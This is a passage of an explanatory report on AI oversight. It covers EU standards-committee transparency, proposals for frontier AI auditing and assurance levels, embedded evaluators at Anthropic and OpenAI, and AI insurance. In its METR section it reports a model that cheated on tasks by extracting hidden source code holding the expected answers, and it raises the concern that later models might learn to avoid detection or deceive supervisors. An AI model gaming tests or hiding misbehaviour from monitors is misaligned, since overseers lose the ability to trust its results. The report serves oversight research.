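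The history of private safety standards supports this argument, since engineers and insurers wrote useful electrical and boiler rules long before most governments knew enough to do so. Other interests also have some influence on JTC 21. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on quality management, and the consumer association ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, along with about 200 other participants.

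The EU pays for part of this through grants for standards work of all kinds, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, the European trade union confederation. Each organisation must spread its grant over many subjects, while a large technology company can assign several employees to AI alone.

Needing experts does not justify hiding who they work for. The committee's code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Publishing each expert's employer, and each consultant's clients, would exclude no one from the committee and would let outsiders see when seven national experts represent one company.

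The Commission has resisted releasing the committee's papers. It argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. This may be right in law, but it means the public gains its right to free access only once the text is settled. Before then, the public can comment mainly through the public enquiry, and the emergency measures allow the committee to leave those comments for the next edition.

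Campaign groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory, similarly accused consultancies hired to help draft the EU's code for general-purpose AI models of having conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed a new standardisation law in October. According to EUbusiness, the law would set clearer deadlines, strengthen the duty to include civil society and small businesses, and provide free access to standards developed under EU law. The Commission expects it to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the member states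 still have to agree to it.

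## Auditors and insurers that examine frontier AI developers directly, 2025 to 2026

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts would use a developer's confidential information to check its safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but on narrower terms than the proposal recommends. Insurers that had to pay for harm caused by AI could also put pressure on developers.

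### What an auditor would examine

Auditors would check claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and do their own tests. They would examine the whole company, including its computers and how it makes decisions about safety, because testing one part alone can mislead. For example, a filter might work well on a public chatbot while the company's own researchers use the same model without it.

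The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour (including loss of control), information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did not cause very serious harm. The comparison is good evidence that the list covers the kinds of harm that have already happened, but little evidence that it covers new ones.

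Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, frontier AI auditors could set their own criteria. They could also change the audit's scope if they found something unexpected. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, a finding that a filter blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests might lapse on the day the company replaced the filter.

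### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditors have to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company gives them | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up | Best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
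| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company manages its risks overall | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to expose a lie | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

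Auditors cannot reach the top two levels because they lack the necessary technical methods and organisations. If a developer said it had never trained a model above a certain size, auditors at AAL-1 might accept a summary of its computing records. At AAL-4, they would need to establish that nobody had altered the records and that the records covered all the company's computers.

Auditors would also need information that a developer might consider too sensitive to share. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse this information and give the auditors only a summary, but the auditors would then need a reason to trust that system. The paper recommends research funding and early trials to make these audits possible and affordable.

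Auditors can catch a company's lie without reaching AAL-4. TÜV Rheinland could have exposed the breast implant manufacturer PIP by comparing the company's gel purchases with its output. AAL-2 would therefore be a valuable improvement, because it relies less on the company's own statements.

Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. But the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of such organisations' evaluations.

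### Tests on the developer's terms

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, according to the survey in Brundage and colleagues' paper. Most of those with special access could still only send requests to a model and read its answers. Assessments were one-off, and developers often updated a system without letting evaluators test it again. Evaluators also paid much more attention to models than to the companies that ran them.

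Developers could influence what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with evaluators, which required them to get written approval before publishing. Anything they learned by using an unreleased model counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators regardless of their results, though some declined.

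METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked under similar conditions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report. METR (2026) made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* similarly describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations.

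The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation also illustrates how hard it is to set a pass mark for a frontier model. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A rule that restricted models above 100 hours would therefore have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol only if the evaluators counted cheating as success.

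METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour. But if a later model misbehaves less, it may simply have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that to rule this out, evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not give them.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

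METR had already tried a broader approach between 16 February and 16 March 2026, when it assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write out before answering.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish reasoned conclusions. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026)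 reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their reports.

METR published its first major assessment under these conditions on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster research leaves less time to make each model safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

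METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and quoted the company's explanation that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

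This improves on the June contract with OpenAI. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders still have to trust that METR chose the right one.

Some evidence suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

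Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will try to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and test whether the models behave as intended. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture may hesitate to publish damaging findings about Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for the evaluation and Accenture is the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says the money should come from a common pool or the government, but neither source exists yet. Gujarat's auditors reported far more honestly when their pay came from a central pool, although the researchers changed several other things at the same time.

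### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced similar projects with four organisations, whose assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions during training, tests or internal use | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
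| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of its behaviour | Independent findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with no results on models used only internally |
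| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers who work with OpenAI's and use Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some made public |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from a forum of AI evaluators.

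OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to delay publication and to redact confidential information, but not to redact evidence simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research something important, Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo Research's right to explain such limits publicly. For instance, if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so.

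Transluce's agreement has a more serious restriction. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish the results. If Transluce found that the model had tried to deceive its supervisors, it could not tell the public, but the finding would reach the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full report.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Transluce agrees that its own access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's project looks like contract work for OpenAI. This seems fair, because the project's main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve training, though it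 may still make the models safer.

It is too early to judge the results because Transluce will not finish its six weeks of work until January 2027. It plans a broader assessment with OpenAI afterwards.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

In 2025, the American start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced AIUC-1, a standard for businesses that sell or use AI agents. These agents carry out tasks such as handling customers' refunds. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. It requires safeguards and technical tests. A tester might, for example, pose as a customer and try to make an agent reveal someone else's address. Schellman, which certified Anthropic and IBM to ISO/IEC 42001, also audits against AIUC-1.

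The tests make AIUC-1 better evidence of how a product behaves than a management certificate. But an agent can pass them even if the developer of the underlying model lost control of another version during training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Their example is an underwriting standard that AIUC proposed. Two of the paper's co-authors work at AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in this idea.

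The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Brundage and colleagues explain that AI risks are hard to insure because they are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. An insurer that excludes these liabilities loses its reason to demand safer AI.

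#### Would AI insurers be as strict as fire insurers?

Early fire insurers had many fires to learn from and paid for much of the damage. AI insurers may soon have similar data on common losses, such as those from agents that issue wrong refunds or leak customers' records. They could then charge more for agents that lack particular safeguards. But insurers have few or no claims from which to price frontier risks. They could learn from audits which safeguards a developer uses, but not how much each one reduces losses.

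Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so their losses may come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and can learn from them. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer will have no claims in most years and a $1 billion bill about once a century. The average annual cost is $10 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer could collect premiums for decades without learning that a safeguard did not work.

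Policy limits weaken the incentive further. Suppose a developer has $500 million of cover, a disaster involving its model would cause $50 billion of damage, and a stricter inspection would cut the yearly chance of that disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The inspection would save society an average of $25 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $250,000, because the insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If the inspection cost $2 million a year, it would be worth doing for society, but the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it.

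A higher limit would help only if an insurer could pay such a claim without going bankrupt. America's nuclear utilities share an insurer that reads the private inspectors' reports, but they also fear accidents at one another's plants. A similar arrangement for AI would probably need the largest developers to insure one another, or a government to require far more cover than developers would buy voluntarily.

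### Management audit, embedded evaluation and insurance standard compared

| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Embedded evaluation | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object examined | Management system, within the client's chosen scope | Models, training and safeguards, within an agreed scope | An AI agent and the controls around it |
| Access | Interviews and samples of records; the client can ask to withhold code and data | Anything from selected models and records to employee-like access | Company records and tests of the agent |
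| Frequency | Yearly | Projects lasting weeks or months, some with follow-ups planned | Yearly certificate, with tests each quarter |
| Independence | The client chooses and pays the certification body | The developer chooses the evaluator; some accept no payment | The client chooses and pays the auditor |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None, though an insurer could refuse cover |

An embedded evaluator is the only one of these inspectors likely to see a dangerous model before its release.

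### Objections and proposed remedies

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The essay is a polemic, but METR's own disclosures partly support the claim that it is too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

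METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts substantial free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive. Its criticism of Anthropic in May suggests that these ties have not stopped it from criticising developers, but evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may still be more cautious than they realise.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. These measures would address conflicts of interest arising from money and careers more easily than those arising from friendships in a small field.

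The shortage of qualified people will be harder to solve. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR is also evaluating OpenAI, so a few specialists may have to cover several companies whose models change every few months. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, so that an expert in cyberattacks need not also be an expert in biology. They also want legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. But if accreditation expands quickly, it could admit people with little experience of frontier models, just as early ISO/IEC 42001 auditors could qualify partly through information security audits.

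No public body oversees these evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The proposed body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want AI companies, investors, insurers and charities to fund independent studies of audit quality. Such studies could repeat some of an evaluator's tests, as the colleges did with pollution measurements in Gujarat.

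Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the accounting model is imperfect because financial auditing still has conflicts of interest and people often expect an audit to guarantee that there was no fraud. People could make the same mistake about AI if a company advertised an evaluation without explaining which models the evaluators saw.

The main weakness is still that these audits depend on the developer's consent. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A developer can release a model even after an evaluator publishes a warning about it. Audit requirements in government purchasing would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. But a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own research would lose few sales by refusing to let auditors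 see it.
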